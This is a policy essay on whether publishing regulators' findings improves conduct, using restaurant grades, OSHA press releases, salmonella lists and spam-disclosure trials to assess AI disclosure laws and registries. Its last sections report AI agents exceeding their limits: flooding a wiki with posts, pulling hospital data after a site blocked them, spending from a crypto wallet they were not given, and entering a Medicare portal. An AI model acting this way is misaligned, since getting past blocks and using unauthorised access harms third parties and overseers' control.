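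The effect on owners could therefore matter more. Dai and Luca found that a restaurant with an alert became less likely to get a second one. Some of this would probably happen anyway, because an unusually bad inspection tends to be followed by a better one. The result depends on how well the comparison allowed for that. Inspectors may also hesitate to give a score that would trigger another alert.

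Alerts can also be wrong. When Yelp introduced them in Los Angeles County, it gave one to more than 70 businesses that were supposed to have a grade of C or worse. According to barfblog, NBC Los Angeles reporters found that at least five of these businesses had received an A or B at their latest inspection. Yelp said it received new county data about once a week. An error rate of around 7% is serious if a false alert harms a restaurant as much as a true one did in San Francisco.

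The county's own website had mistakes too. One Beverly Hills restaurant got a C, paid for a new inspection and got an A, and the C then disappeared from its public history. AI products change more often than kitchens do, so an app store that showed a regulator's findings would need a fast way to update them after a retest while keeping the earlier failure on record.

In June 2013, Louisville, Kentucky, announced that Yelp would show the city's inspection scores. The scores were already on the city's website, so only their visibility changed. *The Effect of Information Salience on Product Quality* (Makofske, 2020) compared independent restaurants with chains, because people rely on Yelp less when they already know the brand. A study of Seattle had found that an extra star on Yelp raised an independent restaurant's revenue by 5% to 9% but had no clear effect on chains.

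Using chains as the comparison group, Makofske estimated that the partnership reduced the inspection points independent restaurants lost by 9% to 14%. The whole improvement came at each restaurant's first inspection after the announcement. Yelp was only starting to post scores that summer, so many owners had probably lost few or no customers by the time they cleaned up. The restaurants improved because they expected publicity.

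In the 2017 draft of the paper, which used 11,399 inspections of 725 independent restaurants and 534 chain restaurants, Makofske also estimated that critical violations, the kind most likely to make people ill, fell by 29% to 37%. The weakness is that the data are inspectors' own records. Louisville fixes the points for each violation, which gives inspectors less room to adjust a score than in Los Angeles. But an inspector can still leave a violation out, and may be more inclined to do so for a family business than for a national chain.

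For AI, the Louisville result suggests that a warning on an app's store page would put the most pressure on little-known companies, whose customers rely on that page for information. People who already use a famous chatbot may never look at its page again.

### The randomised trial in Seattle and King County

In 2017, King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, began requiring restaurants to post signs showing their hygiene rating. Each sign has a face and one of four labels. "Excellent" means that inspectors found few or no high-risk violations over the last four inspections, and "good" and "okay" mean progressively more of them. "Needs to improve" is for restaurants that the county has closed within the past year or had to visit repeatedly. Before the launch, Sarah Schacht, who had twice caught E. coli from food, complained that the information came down to the size of the smile.

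The county had tried to avoid the problems of earlier schemes by averaging several inspections, ignoring minor faults, and adjusting for differences in inspectors' strictness. In 2016 it also sent randomly chosen pairs of inspectors to score the same kitchens separately and used the results for training, which made their scores more consistent.

*Feasible Policy Evaluation by Design* (Handan-Nader, Ho and Elias, 2020) describes how King County came to run the first randomised trial of restaurant grading. Becky Elias, one of its authors, worked for the county's food protection programme. Giving signs to randomly chosen restaurants would not have worked, because officials can rarely tell which restaurant made someone ill. From 2011 to 2016 they received 3,280 complaints, and laboratory tests confirmed a King County restaurant as the source in only 21 of them. Randomising individual restaurants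 would also have ignored competition, since one owner may clean up because the place next door has a better sign.

The county was determined to have grades everywhere by the end of 2017 but could not train all its inspectors at once, so the researchers randomised the order in which areas would start (a stepped-wedge design). They divided most of the county into four regions, and one began grading in each quarter of 2017. A computer program drew the regions so that each had a similar history of foodborne illness from 2011 to 2016. The ordinary administrative districts differed too much from one another to use, and in simulations based on them the usual statistical test found an effect 25% of the time when there was none.

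The researchers kept five possible maps, each with 24 possible starting orders, which made 120 possible rollouts. They drew one of these at random on 13 December 2016. To estimate the effect, they used this model:

illness rate in a region in a given quarter = the region's usual rate + the county-wide change that quarter + the effect of grading, if it has begun there + chance

The county-wide term keeps an outbreak that affects all four regions from being mistaken for an effect of grading, as the egg outbreak was in Los Angeles. The researchers then ran the same calculation for all 120 possible rollouts. If grading had no effect, the result for the real rollout should be typical of the 120. With this method, the trial had an 85% chance of detecting a 20% fall in illness, the size of the effect Jin and Leslie had reported.

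The county also hired three contractors, who had some training from the federal Food and Drug Administration, to observe kitchens using a short checklist. They gave no grades and sent no reports to owners, so they had no reason to be lenient.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of grading | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital admissions for foodborne illness, per 10,000 people | +0.01 | −0.09 to +0.11 |
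| Reported cases of foodborne illness, per 10,000 people | +0.15 | −0.07 to +0.44 |
| Unsafe practices seen by the contractors, in regions with grading | +3% | −12% to +16% |
| Unsafe practices seen by the contractors, at restaurants that had had a graded inspection | −5% | −19% to +7% |
| Complaints about food poisoning, per 10,000 people | +0.13 | −0.03 to +0.30 |
| Outbreaks that officials judged probable or confirmed, per 10,000 people | +0.09 | +0.01 to +0.14 |

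No measure of illness or food handling improved by a statistically significant amount. Reported illness rose by an estimated 14%, which could easily be chance, and the interval's most favourable figure is a fall of about 7%. Handan-Nader and colleagues estimate that a fall of that size in the two most common illnesses would be worth about $220,000 a year. Over two years, preparing the scheme took an estimated 5% to 20% of the effort of the food programme, which had a budget of $11 million.

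Around the time grading began, inspectors recorded far fewer high-risk violations, which count towards the sign, but about the same number of low-risk ones, which do not. The contractors saw no such improvement in the kitchens. Most of the drop came at the start of 2017 in all four regions at once, including those that would not have signs for months. Inspectors also changed areas at that point, but Handan-Nader and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that inspectors were already citing fewer violations in anticipation of grading. The Louisville result therefore needs more caution, because inspectors there also knew that their scores would become more visible.

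The only significant change was that officials confirmed more outbreaks. This could be a benefit, because the signs had a code that people could scan for instructions on reporting food poisoning, and more reports make outbreaks easier to trace. But the increase came mainly from the first region, where contaminated shellfish may have caused some of the outbreaks, and publicity about the launch may also have prompted people to report. A notice inside a chatbot could include a similar link for reporting harmful answers.

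The trial could have missed slower or smaller effects. Every region had grading by the last quarter of 2017, so the comparison between graded and ungraded regions covers only nine months. In New York, scores at first inspections took roughly a year to become better than they were before grading. King County owners who clean up may also wait a while for a better sign. The sign is based on four inspections to make it more reliable, so old results must drop out first. The county found in 2018 that some owners were not posting their signs, and heavier penalties for that might have changed the result. The trial also did not measure whether customers changed where they ate.

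Even so, a large and immediate effect like the one reported for Los Angeles now looks very unlikely, at least for a scheme like King County's. This is compatible with San Francisco's Yelp users turning away from low-scoring restaurants, because those restaurants were a tiny share of the total and their customers could go elsewhere without any measurable change in the city's health.

The trial cost much less than the scheme it tested, with $1,450 spent on hospital data and about $86,000 on contractors. A regulator introducing AI ratings would also have to rate some products before others, and could choose the order at random. It would need to decide beforehand which harms to count, and have someone other than its own graders count them.

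## Published lists of offenders in other industries

Most of the restaurant evidence comes from schemes that grade every kitchen. A registry of non-compliance needs separate evidence because few customers are likely to look it up. Governments have published the names of offenders in fields such as workplace safety, chicken processing and tax, and researchers found that much of the improvement came from firms not yet on the lists.

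### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency, can inspect only a small fraction of the firms it regulates. In 2016, OSHA and its state counterparts carried out 75,000 inspections, reaching less than 1% of 8 million workplaces. In May 2009, the agency told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. About 1% of inspections led to penalties that large. The offices sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications. David Michaels, then the agency's head, called the approach "regulation by shaming".

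*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used the cutoff to measure the effect of publicity. An employer fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but is more likely to appear in the local paper. The study therefore compared later inspection results at other workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres of employers fined just above and just below the cutoff. OSHA had not announced the policy publicly, so neighbouring firms could learn about it only from the coverage, and employers had no reason to try to keep their fines below the cutoff.

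The regional offices did not follow the rule strictly. According to the online appendix to Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming*, a fine above the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by 24 percentage points, and neighbouring workplaces went on to have 0.40 fewer violations per inspection. If the press releases caused the whole difference, the effect of one release was:

0.40 ÷ 0.24 ≈ 1.7 fewer violations per inspection

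Neighbours of employers fined just below the cutoff averaged 2.3 violations, so this is a fall of 73%. The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from about 0.4 to 2.9 fewer violations. The top of that range exceeds the 2.3 violations there were to prevent, and the true fall could be closer to 20%. The effect was smaller over wider areas, at about 0.8 fewer violations for all workplaces within 10 kilometres and 0.7 within 50.

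Earlier research had found that an OSHA inspection reduces later violations at the same workplace by 28% to 48%, so bad publicity for a neighbour seems to have worked better than an inspection. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to achieve as much as one press release. Johnson's (2017) draft of *Regulation by Shaming* had put the figure at 40 or more, but it counted only inspected workplaces within 5 kilometres of each fined employer, about 20 per employer. The higher figure appears to include firms up to 50 kilometres away. Press releases cannot replace inspections, because OSHA needs an inspection before it has anything to publicise.

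In the draft, Johnson checked the result by trying a series of false cutoffs, none of which produced an effect. Another check used two regions that had already applied the $40,000 rule before 2009. Neighbouring firms had improved there but not in the other regions. Serious accidents fell too. Over three years, neighbours of employers fined above the cutoff had 0.13 fewer inspections prompted by a death or by an accident that put at least three workers in hospital, 47% below the comparison group's average. Such accidents are rare and the result is only just statistically significant, but it measures harm, which the restaurant studies have struggled to do.

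Employers seem to have worried about how workers would react to the publicity. Johnson found that a press release led to 1.8 fewer violations at neighbouring firms in counties where inspectors had often found a union present, but made no difference where they had rarely found one. The same split appeared between states with and without "right-to-work" laws, which weaken unions by letting workers decline to pay dues. States with strong unions differ from others in many ways, so this evidence is only suggestive. The effect was also larger in places where the main newspaper served a small area and was more likely to print the story.

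Business customers can also react to publicity about violations. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy reports that Starbucks dropped a flavouring manufacturer one week after OSHA publicised the manufacturer's violations. Company lawyers told OSHA's former head that their clients feared a press release more than a fine.

Few shoppers were involved in any of this, so an AI registry might work even though few users would read it. An AI company's staff might fill the role unions played for OSHA, since skilled engineers can usually find another job. But the 210 figure depends on how many firms were near each offender. A finding against one companion app could worry the makers of hundreds of others, while one against a leading chatbot company would worry only a few direct rivals.

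### Salmonella in chicken plants

The US Food Safety and Inspection Service tests chicken carcasses for salmonella in sets of 51. For most of the 2000s, a plant passed if no more than 12 were contaminated. The agency had little power over plants that failed, because a court ruled in 2001 that it could not shut them down for poor salmonella results. In *Producer Response to Public Disclosure of Food-Safety Information*, Ollinger and Bovay followed 185 plants from 2000 to 2010, while the agency moved towards publishing plants' names.

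In 2006 the US Food Safety and Inspection Service created a top category for chicken plants with Salmonella on no more than 6 of 51 carcasses tested. It warned that it would favour naming the other plants unless 90% reached that category, and in March 2008 it began naming them. The table, calculated from Ollinger and Bovay's counts, gives the share of yearly plant results that met the top category's standard.

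| Years | What the agency was doing | All plants | Plants with poor results before 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2003 | Testing without naming plants | 65% | 27% |
| 2004–2005 | Watching failing plants more closely | 53% | 47% |
| 2006–2007 | Threatening to name plants | 77% | 81% |
| 2008–2010 | Naming plants | 89% | 87% |

Most of the improvement came before the agency named anyone. Ollinger and Bovay estimate that the share of contaminated carcasses fell by 6 to 10 percentage points after the agency threatened in 2006 to publish names, and by another 3 to 5 points once it did. These estimates add up to more than the actual fall, from about 12% to between 5% and 7%, partly because the model assumes that contamination would otherwise have kept rising. The size of the estimated effect depends on that assumption.

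Every plant faced the threat at the same time, so the study has no proper comparison group. Plants that processed pigs or ground beef came under some of the same new oversight without the threat of naming, and their results did not change in response. Ollinger and Bovay treat this as only suggestive, because contamination in those industries had followed a different trend. The plants' salmonella results came from a laboratory, though, unlike restaurant scores.

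The likely readers of this list were companies that buy chicken. Around 2000, about two-thirds of the plants already had contracts that set stricter safety standards than the government's, and buyers with such contracts would want to know if a supplier was on the list. AI has similar buyers, such as a school district choosing a tutoring system or a bank choosing a model for its customer service. Companion apps sell directly to individuals, so their makers would face less pressure from institutional buyers. Ollinger and Bovay cite research in which investors reacted badly to meat recalls, but a recall takes a product off the market, and being listed does not.

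Tax debtors in Slovenia responded much as the chicken plants did. Dwenger and Treber found that when the government threatened to publish debtors' names, companies cut their tax debt by 8.5% and individuals by 5%. Companies responded most in industries where reputation was likely to matter. Publishing the first list reduced the named debtors' debts slightly further, but the effect soon faded.

An AI regulator could use this by announcing a publication date and giving companies a few months to fix their products first. But companies have to believe the regulator will publish. The chicken regulator first proposed publishing plants' results in 2003, then withdrew the proposal. After that, only the worst-performing plants improved, and Ollinger and Bovay attribute their progress to the closer oversight that began in 2004.

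### A website that almost nobody visited

The most relevant digital evidence comes from a randomised experiment on spam. An organisation that sends a lot of spam usually has computers that criminals have infected, so outsiders can use outgoing spam as a rough measure of poor security. In January 2014, He, Lee and colleagues (2015, *Cybersecurity Policies Design and Evaluation*) divided 7,919 American organisations into three groups. The first group received nothing. Organisations in the second received private emails with their spam levels, their ranking within their industry and the addresses of their infected machines. Those in the third received the same emails, plus a notice that anyone could look up the results on a public website.

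Neither the private emails nor publishing the results had a significant effect on the average organisation. Among the quarter that had sent the most spam, at least 48 messages a month, the private emails made no clear difference. But those whose results were public sent about 30% as much spam as the heavy spammers in the group that heard nothing.

This was the only significant result among eight comparisons, so it could be due to chance, although He and colleagues had reasons to expect publicity to affect heavy spammers most. The journal version, *How Would Information Disclosure Influence Organizations' Outbound Spam Volume?* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2016), reached the same conclusion with additional statistical methods.

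The public website had only 2,370 visitors. Most came directly, which He and colleagues take to mean that they clicked the link in the emails. So the list's main readers were probably the organisations on it, and the possibility that customers or rivals would look seems to have been enough to influence them. The emails also told each organisation which machines to fix. Correcting a chatbot's behaviour might be much harder than cleaning an infected computer, even if the regulator sent the AI company every failed test.

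*Information Disclosure and Security Vulnerability Awareness*, by Zhuang, Choi and colleagues, reports a later experiment on 1,262 firms in Hong Kong, mainland China, Singapore, Malaysia, Taiwan and Macau. The researchers emailed security reports to half of the firms and published those firms' results online. Outgoing spam from these firms fell significantly compared with the other half, but the number of fraudulent "phishing" websites on their servers did not fall overall. Few firms opened the public site. Because the treated firms got both the emails and the publicity, the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

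### Objections to naming

The US health department publishes a list of data breaches, which the industry calls the "wall of shame". According to RealClearHealth's *The Shameful 'Wall of Shame' at HHS* (2016), the department must post any breach thought to have exposed at least 500 patients' records. Brookings' *Tear down this health care information breach wall of shame* objects that the entries do not explain how a breach happened or whether the organisation was at fault. On the list, a hospital that had a laptop stolen despite sensible precautions looks the same as one that ignored security.

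Michael Burgess, a Republican congressman, complained in 2017 that the list could defame hospitals that were victims of large cyberattacks. NetSec.news' *HHS Considers Making Changes to the OCR Wall of Shame* reports that Roger Severino, who ran the office responsible, defended the list as an important source of information for the public. The department could shorten how long a breach stays on the list, but removing the list would probably take an act of Congress.

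The list also does not seem to have driven many patients away from hospitals. Brookings (2016) says that breaches used to have little or no effect on health organisations' revenue, so they had little reason to spend money on security. Hospitals do worry about their image, however. *Understanding the Relationship Between Data Breaches and Hospital Advertising Expenditures* (2019) found that a breach was associated with a 64% increase in a hospital's yearly advertising. An AI company with a large marketing budget could also respond to a bad listing by advertising more.

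A registry of non-compliance avoids part of the fairness problem, because it would list only companies that a regulator had found breaking a rule. But findings can be wrong, and restaurant appeals in New York often succeeded. OSHA did not wait for appeals when it fined a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, $73,275 on 16 April 2009. It issued a press release immediately, and the local paper ran the story on the day of the release. Starbucks dropped a supplier within a week, and a successful appeal a year later may not bring such a customer back.

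Waiting for every appeal to finish would be fairer, but a company with good lawyers could keep its name off the list until it had replaced the product. One compromise is to publish each entry after a short, fixed delay, marked as under appeal if necessary. The OSHA evidence suggests that a modest delay would weaken deterrence only a little, since neighbouring firms were still doing better up to three years after a fine. A delay could also reduce press coverage, as OSHA's offices sometimes skipped a press release because the details had reached them too late to be news.

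Being named may not push some firms to improve. After the chicken regulator began naming plants in 2008, those with good or middling records cut contamination by another 4 to 6 percentage points, while those with poor records did not improve significantly. Ollinger and Bovay suspect that some of the persistent offenders sold to less demanding buyers and found it cheaper to accept extra testing than to clean up. These offenders were few, though, since by then even the plants with poor records reached the top category 87% of the time.

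Publicity can also improve the behavior of the firms it names. In Johnson's data, employers fined just below the OSHA cutoff averaged 2.5 violations at later inspections, and those fined above it had 1.4 fewer. The sample was small, and the result was no longer significant when Johnson left out inspections that followed a complaint, referral or accident. For an AI company that doesn't care about its reputation, the regulator would need something stronger, such as fines or an order to withdraw the product.

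A list can also be so long that no one on it stands out. The breach list includes every case above a fixed size, whereas OSHA publicised roughly the worst 1% of its inspections and California names only its 500 largest tax debtors. California also warns those debtors first and threatens to suspend their licences (Angaretis, Galle and colleagues, 2024, *Non-Monetary Sanctions as Tax Enforcement Tools*).

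The chicken case shows that the threat of a public list can work even when the list would be long. It worked when almost half of the yearly results would have put a plant on the list. But there were fewer than 200 plants, and their professional buyers knew which ones they dealt with. A public list of AI products would need a higher bar for inclusion, or at least a way to sort entries by severity. Otherwise, a chatbot that gave dangerous advice to someone in crisis could be hard to find among hundreds of apps that had left out a disclosure notice.

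## Laws and cases: how AI failures are made public today

By December 2026 the European Union, Britain, the United States, Japan and China each had at least one official way to publish AI companies' failures, but lawmakers designed few of these to help people choose between products. Some failures still become public only because a company chooses to disclose them or someone else finds them.

### The European database

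The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, provides for a public database of AI systems. Under *Article 71*, hosted by the Future of Life Institute, the European Commission runs the database, providers enter the details of their own systems, and public bodies add an entry when they use one. Lawmakers wanted the public to be able to search it by keyword for free, according to the Act's preamble, which the institute also hosts.

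The database holds what providers declare about themselves and their systems. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* lists the fields: the provider's name and contact details, the system's purpose, a short account of how it works, the countries where it is on sale, a declaration that it complies with the law, and its status (on the market, no longer on the market, or recalled). No field records a regulator's findings. If an authority found that a CV-screening tool marked women down and ordered the provider to fix it, the entry could look the same before and after. A recall would show only once the provider had updated the entry, and readers could not tell whether the provider had acted voluntarily.

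Most of the AI products that people use every day will not be in the database. Only systems on a list of sensitive uses need to register, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* page for the database. The list covers areas such as hiring, education and policing. Chatbots and companion apps normally fall into a lighter category, where the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. When it proposed the law, the Commission estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements, according to its general *Frequently Asked Questions* on the Act.

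Some of the database is also closed to the public. *Article 49* puts certain systems in a secure section that only the Commission and some national authorities can open, and sends critical infrastructure systems to national registers instead. Private companies that use a registered system do not have to record that they use it. A job applicant could therefore look up a CV-screening tool but not find out from the database whether the employer uses it.

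A provider can also decide that its system is not high-risk, even though it is on the list of sensitive uses. The Commission wanted to drop the duty to register such systems, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The final law kept the duty but removed two requirements in the older text, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. Providers no longer have to summarise their reasons or name the countries where the system is on sale. Authorities can still ask for the full assessment, but the public sees only which legal exemption the provider chose.

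### When the European duties begin

A package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, three days after publication, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It postponed the duties for the listed sensitive uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to 2 August 2028. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and national authorities that were not ready.

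The amendments in effect delay the registration duty until December 2027, although their text does not postpone it. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delays sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and the registration duty is in section 5. But section 1 contains the rules that decide which systems count as high-risk, so the duty has nothing to apply to until those rules take effect. The Commission's timeline also gives December 2027 for the listed uses.

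A version of the site is already online, labelled "POC", probably for "proof of concept". Its front page, the European Commission's *Welcome to the High-Risk AI Systems Database*, describes registration as an existing obligation and promises a comprehensive view of AI systems across the EU. The site won't be able to offer that for some time, because systems already on sale before the new date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, although public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

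Public registers of AI systems are older than the Act. In 2020, Amsterdam and Helsinki began listing the algorithms their city governments used. In the United States, the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 would have required the Federal Trade Commission to publish a repository of systems that make important decisions about people, but Congress did not pass it. In 2023, Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national registry of large AI models, mainly so that the government would know what companies were building. Both proposals would have listed systems rather than violations. The AI Incident Database, which has collected reports of harm since 2020, is closer to a list of failures, but its editors rely largely on press coverage and do not make official findings.

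### What European regulators publish

The EU's enforcement powers are more promising than its database. Member states and the Commission share enforcement, which *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) calls a hybrid model, and the rules on publication depend on which of them is in charge.

Since the amendments, the AI Office, a part of the Commission, has had sole charge of two groups of products. One is AI systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, which covers the best-known chatbots. The other is AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include AI in medical devices and other regulated products. When the AI Office finds that a company has broken the Act, it must adopt a formal decision and publish it with the names of the parties, its main content and any penalty (Future of Life Institute, *Article 75d*).

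The same duty applies when a company avoids a finding by making binding promises to comply. It also seems to apply when a case is closed without finding a breach, since the same article covers those decisions and the fines. If so, a company that was investigated but did nothing wrong would get an official document to show its customers.

The AI Office must send the company its preliminary findings before it decides a case, but it need not publish them. Users would therefore hear nothing official until the company has had the chance to see the file and reply, and the Office has reached its decision. The Office has been able to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026, so there has been little time for a first decision. It has made it easier for people to report problems. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* describes a general complaints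 tool and a channel for whistleblowers, both updated on 31 July, and a third route for companies that build on other firms' models.

National market surveillance authorities, which also check toys and electrical goods, handle AI products outside the AI Office's remit. Their powers come from a 2019 regulation on product safety checks (EUR-Lex, 2024). They must publish any information they consider relevant to protecting end users, which leaves them a lot of discretion. Their duty to inform the public is firmer when a company fails to correct a breach and they withdraw, recall or restrict the product. They normally have to give the company at least ten working days to respond before acting, unless the matter is urgent.

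Under this split, OpenAI or Google would face compulsory publication of any breach by their own chatbots, but a national authority could choose how much to publish about a breach by a small companion app that runs on another company's model. This is odd, because the evidence from Louisville's restaurants suggests that publicity puts the most pressure on little-known businesses.

The 2019 regulation also allows something close to a hygiene grade posted in a restaurant window. An authority can require a company to put clear warnings in the local language on a product, or to alert the users at risk, but only if the product is dangerous under certain conditions or for certain users. A companion app that is reasonably safe for adults but not for children would fit that description well. The AI Office has the same power. Lawmakers wrote it with physical goods in mind, and it is not obvious how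 to "affix" a warning to a chatbot, though an opening screen seems the natural place.

### Britain's notices to users

Under Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, the communications regulator, Ofcom, can fine online services that fail to protect users from illegal content or children from harmful material. It can publish its own account of the case, and it can order the provider to publish the details of a decision or notify its users directly. Ofcom can also set how and when the provider does this. It could therefore make an app show its users a notice of a ruling against the app.

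The UK's Online Safety Act covers AI products unevenly. Parliament wrote it for search engines, pornography sites and services where people share content with one another. In November 2024 Ofcom said that a chatbot could fall under the Act if, for example, users could share the bots they had made, or if the chatbot searched several websites. A private conversation between one person and one chatbot could fall outside it. In February 2026 ministers promised to close that gap for illegal content.

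In November 2025, in one of its early cases, Ofcom fined Itai Tech £50,000 for having no proper age checks on its "nudification" site, which used AI to undress people in photographs. The public learned of the fine from Ofcom's announcement and the newspapers. A notice on the site would have reached its users more reliably, but many might not have cared, since the violation was a failure to restrict access.

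### American orders and incident reports

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has no list of bad AI products, but some of its settlements require the company to write to its customers. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called a robot lawyer. An FTC order finalized in February 2025 required it to pay $193,000 and warn people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the limits of its legal features. Workado advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, but the FTC alleged it was right only 53% of the time on general writing. Workado had to email its customers about the settlement.

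The most useful of these notices went to schools. Evolv Technologies sold AI security scanners and, according to the FTC, exaggerated how well they detected weapons. Its 2024 settlement required it to tell certain schools that they could cancel their contracts. The notice dealt with two of the obstacles to a user response, because the schools learned about the problem and could leave contracts that might have tied them in for years.

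Such letters reach the right people, but they arrive late and only once, so someone who discovers the product a year later doesn't get one. The FTC's cases also mostly concern false advertising, so a company that makes few claims about its product may face little risk from them. The agency's policy also changes with its leadership. In December 2025, after the White House had called for lighter regulation, the FTC set aside an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service.

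California and New York have passed laws covering developers of the most powerful models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since 1 January 2026. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also publish their safety frameworks, and larger ones must summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. But the incident reports stay confidential. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymous yearly summary that combines the cases, so readers may not learn whose model was involved.

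New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office inside the state's financial regulator will issue annual reports. As under California's law, developers' reports go mainly to the government. An unpublished report may still lead officials to act, but it cannot prompt users to leave, and it puts less pressure on a company's reputation than a published one would.

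Two narrower rules make more information public. New York City makes employers post the results of bias audits of some hiring tools. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to publish their procedure for conversations about suicide. From July 2027 they must also report every year how often they referred users to a crisis service, and the state's Office of Suicide Prevention will post the figures. Readers could easily misinterpret those figures, because an app with many referrals may attract more people in distress or may be better at noticing them.

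### Japan and China

Japan's law on promoting AI, fully in force since September 2025, has no fines. It tells the government to look into cases where AI has harmed people's rights and then to give companies guidance, advice and information. Officials have said that in serious cases this includes naming the company publicly. The law does not set out a procedure for naming, such as a threshold or a right of appeal. In January 2026, when X's chatbot Grok was producing sexualised images of real people, the minister in charge of AI policy, Kimi Onoda, told reporters that the government had asked X to improve. This put X in the news but left no permanent record that users could look up.

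Chinese regulators routinely name apps that break privacy rules. The industry ministry tests apps, privately orders companies to fix violations by a deadline, and publishes the names of the apps that miss it. App stores may then have to remove apps that still aren't fixed. American regulators used a similar threat on chicken plants. In May 2025 a notification centre under the police ministry named 35 apps that had collected personal data unlawfully, including two well-known chatbots. The centre found that Zhipu Qingyan had collected more data than its users had agreed to, and that Kimi had collected data unrelated to what the app did. The notice identified each app's version and the store it came from. Any AI registry would need this detail, since a finding about one version may be wrong about the next.

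China also has a licence that users can see. Companies must file generative AI services with the authorities before offering them to the public, and the internet regulator publishes the list, which had 346 services by March 2025. An app that uses a filed model must show the model's name and filing number in a prominent place or on its product page. The number shows that the model passed the review but gives no grade. The review covers political content as well as safety, so a filing number is at least as much evidence of obedience to the censors as of protection for users.

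### OpenAI's list of incidents

OpenAI began publishing incidents after others had exposed some of them. On 4 September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had made about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The wiki had seen about 20 edits in the previous ten years. A day later OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such cases. It also argued that the field lacked standards for when to report them, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*.

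OpenAI published the first six reports under the new framework on 17 September (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By 16 October the page listed 19 incidents, the earliest from January and the latest from 6 October. Most had happened in May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes the four most recently disclosed, all from June. OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September.

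OpenAI marked two of the four incidents as critical. In one, a model the company was testing downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first blocked it. The question of whether this was ethical appears several times in the model's written reasoning before it went ahead. In another incident, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, having reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned". OpenAI has since blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and says it has improved its monitoring.

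This is far more detail than any law in Europe or America would have made public, and an engineer at another AI company could learn a lot from it. It is much weaker as a guide for users. Many of the incidents happened in training or testing, so users can learn little from them about the product on their phones. OpenAI chooses the cases, writes the descriptions and decides what counts as critical. It did not name the government website. By 26 September it had warned more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). The list may still be complete, since one incident can affect many organisations, but outsiders cannot check.

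A company can also be worse off for publishing a voluntary list. One with 19 published incidents looks worse than a rival that publishes no list, even if its models are safer. The rival would be under pressure to disclose only if customers assumed the worst about its silence, and salad-dressing buyers did not do that when labels left out the fat content. OpenAI also found many of its cases by going back through old records. If each new entry lost it customers or brought a fine, it would have less reason to look.

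### The breach of the Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI model got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The model had no account or password, but the portal's public page for requesting reports passed its commands to the server, which ran them. Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) gives the fullest timeline, drawing on the Guardian, TechCrunch and OpenAI's statement.

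| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The model enters the portal |
| Mid-August | OpenAI finds the activity while reviewing old records |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare payments |
| 11 September | Staff read the email |
| 15 September | The agency tells Australia's cyber-security service |
| 22 September | The agency first contacts OpenAI for details |
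| By 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, makes the breach public |

The email was five paragraphs long. Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). He raised the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*). The model had reached four government systems in all. OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the model had seen any individual's records (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*). Albanese described the direct effects as minor but called the incident completely unacceptable.

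OpenAI's notice came 84 days after the breach. The company did not notice the breach for about 58 of those days, and spent about 26 investigating it. OpenAI has accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. A legal deadline that started on discovery, as in California and New York, could have shortened only the second period. Shortening the first would have required better monitoring. A reporting rule also depends on the recipient reading the reports. The government took another 12 days to contact OpenAI, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts show delays and worries in Canberra too.

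California's law would probably not have required a report, because its definition of a critical incident mostly covers death, injury or catastrophic risk, and nobody was hurt. The EU database would not have shown the breach either, because it does not record incidents.

The people this breach put at risk were also not OpenAI's customers. An Australian whose health records are on a government server cannot protect them by switching to another chatbot, however clear the warning on the app. A published finding could reduce this kind of harm only by alarming the company, its investors or its business clients enough that the company changes its behaviour.

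### Which comes closest to a grade card

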